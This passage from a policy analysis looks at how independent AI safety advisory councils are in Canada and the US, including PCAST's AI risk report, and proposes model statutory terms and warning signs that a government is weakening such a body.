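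Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers on AI safety, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and governance, also sit on the council. Both could resign and still find an audience. But AI research is expensive, so people who avoid company money often need public money, which can make them less independent of government. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) links to reports that Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero, has Canadian and German backing, and that Mila, the research institute another member leads, was negotiating new federal funding.

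Peter Gluckman made the case for this kind of design in New Zealand. A prime minister who helps choose the questions will probably read the answers, and can order several departments to act on them. Canada also has other advisers. ISED, the federal industry department, says the new council will build on its existing AI council, which dates from 2019, and on a separate group that advises on AI risks. If those groups keep their access, the government can still hear unwelcome advice from them. The danger is that it will listen to the risk group without acting on its advice, and make its decisions with the prime minister's council.

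The score of 1 out of 16 therefore measures how well the council's independence is protected, not how useful the council is likely to be. The council is a reasonable sounding board for a prime minister, but its founding text does not support calling its advice independent.

#### The US president's science council

Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) by executive order in January 2025. Under the order, the president appoints up to 24 members, and those from outside government are unpaid (Federal Register, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025). Two White House advisers sit on the council and chair it. The members respond to requests from the president or the chairs, and the Energy Department pays the costs. The order gave PCAST a two-year term, and a second order extended that term in September 2025 (Federal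 Register).

The order's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is an awkward starting point for studying risk. The council was also slow to start. In February 2026, members of Congress complained that they could find no recent public record of its membership or progress (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). The White House named the first 13 members a month later.

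Almost all the announced members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) are current or former chief executives, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The only university scientist is the physicist John Martinis. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists and only two were chief executives.

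NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, agreed in October 2026 to commission a report from PCAST on AI risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, who co-chairs PCAST, was also due to take part in the task force from outside government, so he would help both to commission the report and to write it. Hindustan Times reported that officials had already said the task force would leave managing risks mainly to industry. That settled in advance who should manage the risks, which is one of the main questions a risk report ought to examine.

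There is still a case for asking these people. They know things about their own systems that no outside adviser can find out, and they can put a recommendation into practice the next morning. The president is also more likely to listen to them than to a panel of academics.

Low formal independence doesn't rule out a good report either. President Kennedy's science committee had little more protection than PCAST, and its panel produced the critical report on pesticides in 1963. But most of that panel's members had nothing to gain from selling pesticides. PCAST could set up a similar panel, because its order allows it to create technical groups and lets the chairs request security clearances for the groups' members. Cleared scientists without shares in AI companies could write the report, and PCAST could publish it, name the group's members and show any changes the council made. Without something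 like this, readers should treat the report as the industry's view of its own risks, which would still be useful to have.

### Would the pending American bills create a council?

The AI bills before Congress do not appear to create an advisory committee, judging from published accounts of their main provisions. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license outside organisations to assess developers (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Developers would have to publish information about their models and report safety incidents (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep a way to shut their systems down. Another proposal would ask NIST for guidelines on controlling AI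 agents. None had become law by early December 2026, and the full texts could still contain a committee that the summaries leave out.

Congress has less need to create a new council because a 2020 law already established a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee to advise the president. Its members drafted a report for the incoming administration in January 2025 (NAIAC (2025)). Congress could amend the law to give the committee a safety remit, protection against dismissal and a right to see test results. This would probably be easier than creating a new body, though the statute alone would not ensure that a president convenes the committee.

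A council can say that a company's plan, or the government's whole policy, is inadequate. The new auditors would not do this job, because they would check only whether the company follows its plan.

### Model terms for a council

These terms are for a watchdog. A private adviser needs far fewer.

| Subject | Model term |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute creates the council, and only the legislature can end it or change its remit |
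| Members | Twelve people serve single six-year terms, and two terms end each year |
| Appointment | The national academies publish a shortlist for each seat after an open call. The minister chooses within 60 days, or the academies' first choice takes the seat |
| Conflicts | No member may work for, have a contract with or own shares in an AI developer, or have done so in the past year. Members also declare government grants |
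| Removal | A retired judge may remove a member for misconduct, incapacity or an undisclosed conflict, and publishes the reasons |
| Money and staff | The legislature sets a three-year budget. The council hires its own staff and takes no money from AI companies |
| Remit | The council may examine any serious risk from AI without a request. Another body advises on promoting the industry |
| Evidence | The government's testers share all their results, including those on domestic models. The council may ask a regulator to demand more from companies, and publishes a count of refusals |
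| Secrecy | At least four members and two staff hold security clearances. Every classified report has a public summary of its conclusions |
| Publication | Urgent warnings become public within seven days of reaching the minister, and other advice within 30 |
| Response | Government answers an urgent warning within 14 days and other advice within four months, with reasons |

With these terms, a new government would need three and a half years to choose a majority of seven members (7 × 6 / 12). The appointment rule would also stop a minister from weakening the council by leaving seats empty, which most older charters do not prevent.

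Someone who understands today's AI models may be out of date well before a six-year term ends. The council can bring in younger specialists for a few months at a time, without giving them votes. Shorter terms would keep members more current but would let each government replace them sooner, which is probably the worse problem for a watchdog.

The conflict rule will exclude some excellent people, and a one-year gap doesn't stop a member from hoping for a company job afterwards. A ban on taking such jobs for several years would solve this but would make recruitment even harder. Publishing every member's next employer is a weaker rule, but one that founders could realistically get adopted.

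Companies will object most to the rule on evidence, and where testing is voluntary, they may stop cooperating if test results go to more people. Whoever sets up the council could start by giving it only the testers' conclusions and the right to question the testers in private. This is much less than full access, but the council could still notice if officials had softened a finding.

If a government will accept only three of these terms, those on removal, evidence and publication are probably the most useful. They would let members learn something important and say it in public for as long as the council exists. Candidates can still negotiate personal protections, such as the right to publish a dissent, in their appointment letters.

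The council will also need defenders other than the companies it examines. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers for more money and support for the American testing centre, according to ABC News. Such support is welcome, but a company may withdraw it after an unflattering report.

### Early signs of trouble

The signs below are listed roughly in the order they tend to appear when a government gradually weakens an advisory body. Each can have an innocent explanation.

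| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Ministers stop asking about risks, or ask only how to speed up adoption | The government has just settled its policy on risk |
| Data and security clearances arrive late | Company lawyers and vetting officers are slow |
| Seats stay empty, or an acting head stays for months | Good candidates are scarce |
| Officials postpone meetings without setting new dates | An election or a government shutdown |
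| A newer group closer to the leader gets the important questions | The subject has outgrown one council |
| Reports wait for approval, or publication stops | A real security problem |
| The name, remit or reporting line changes | A reorganisation across government |
| The government cuts the budget, dismisses members or closes the body | Savings or reforms that affect many bodies equally |

One warning sign means little, but several within a year are hard to attribute to chance. Between April and November 2026, the American testing centre lost a new director within days, paused its public evaluations and was asked to report informally to the White House. The signs tend to come in order, but a hostile new government may skip the early ones and close the body, as Australia's did when it closed the Climate Commission on its second day in office. A lack of early signs therefore doesn't prove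 that a council is safe.

The earliest signs that a council is losing its independence are easy to miss because each looks like an ordinary delay. A council can make them visible by publishing one page every six months that lists its empty seats, postponed meetings, unanswered data requests and how many days each report has waited for approval. It should start in its first year, while relations with the government are good, so that the page is less likely to look like an accusation.
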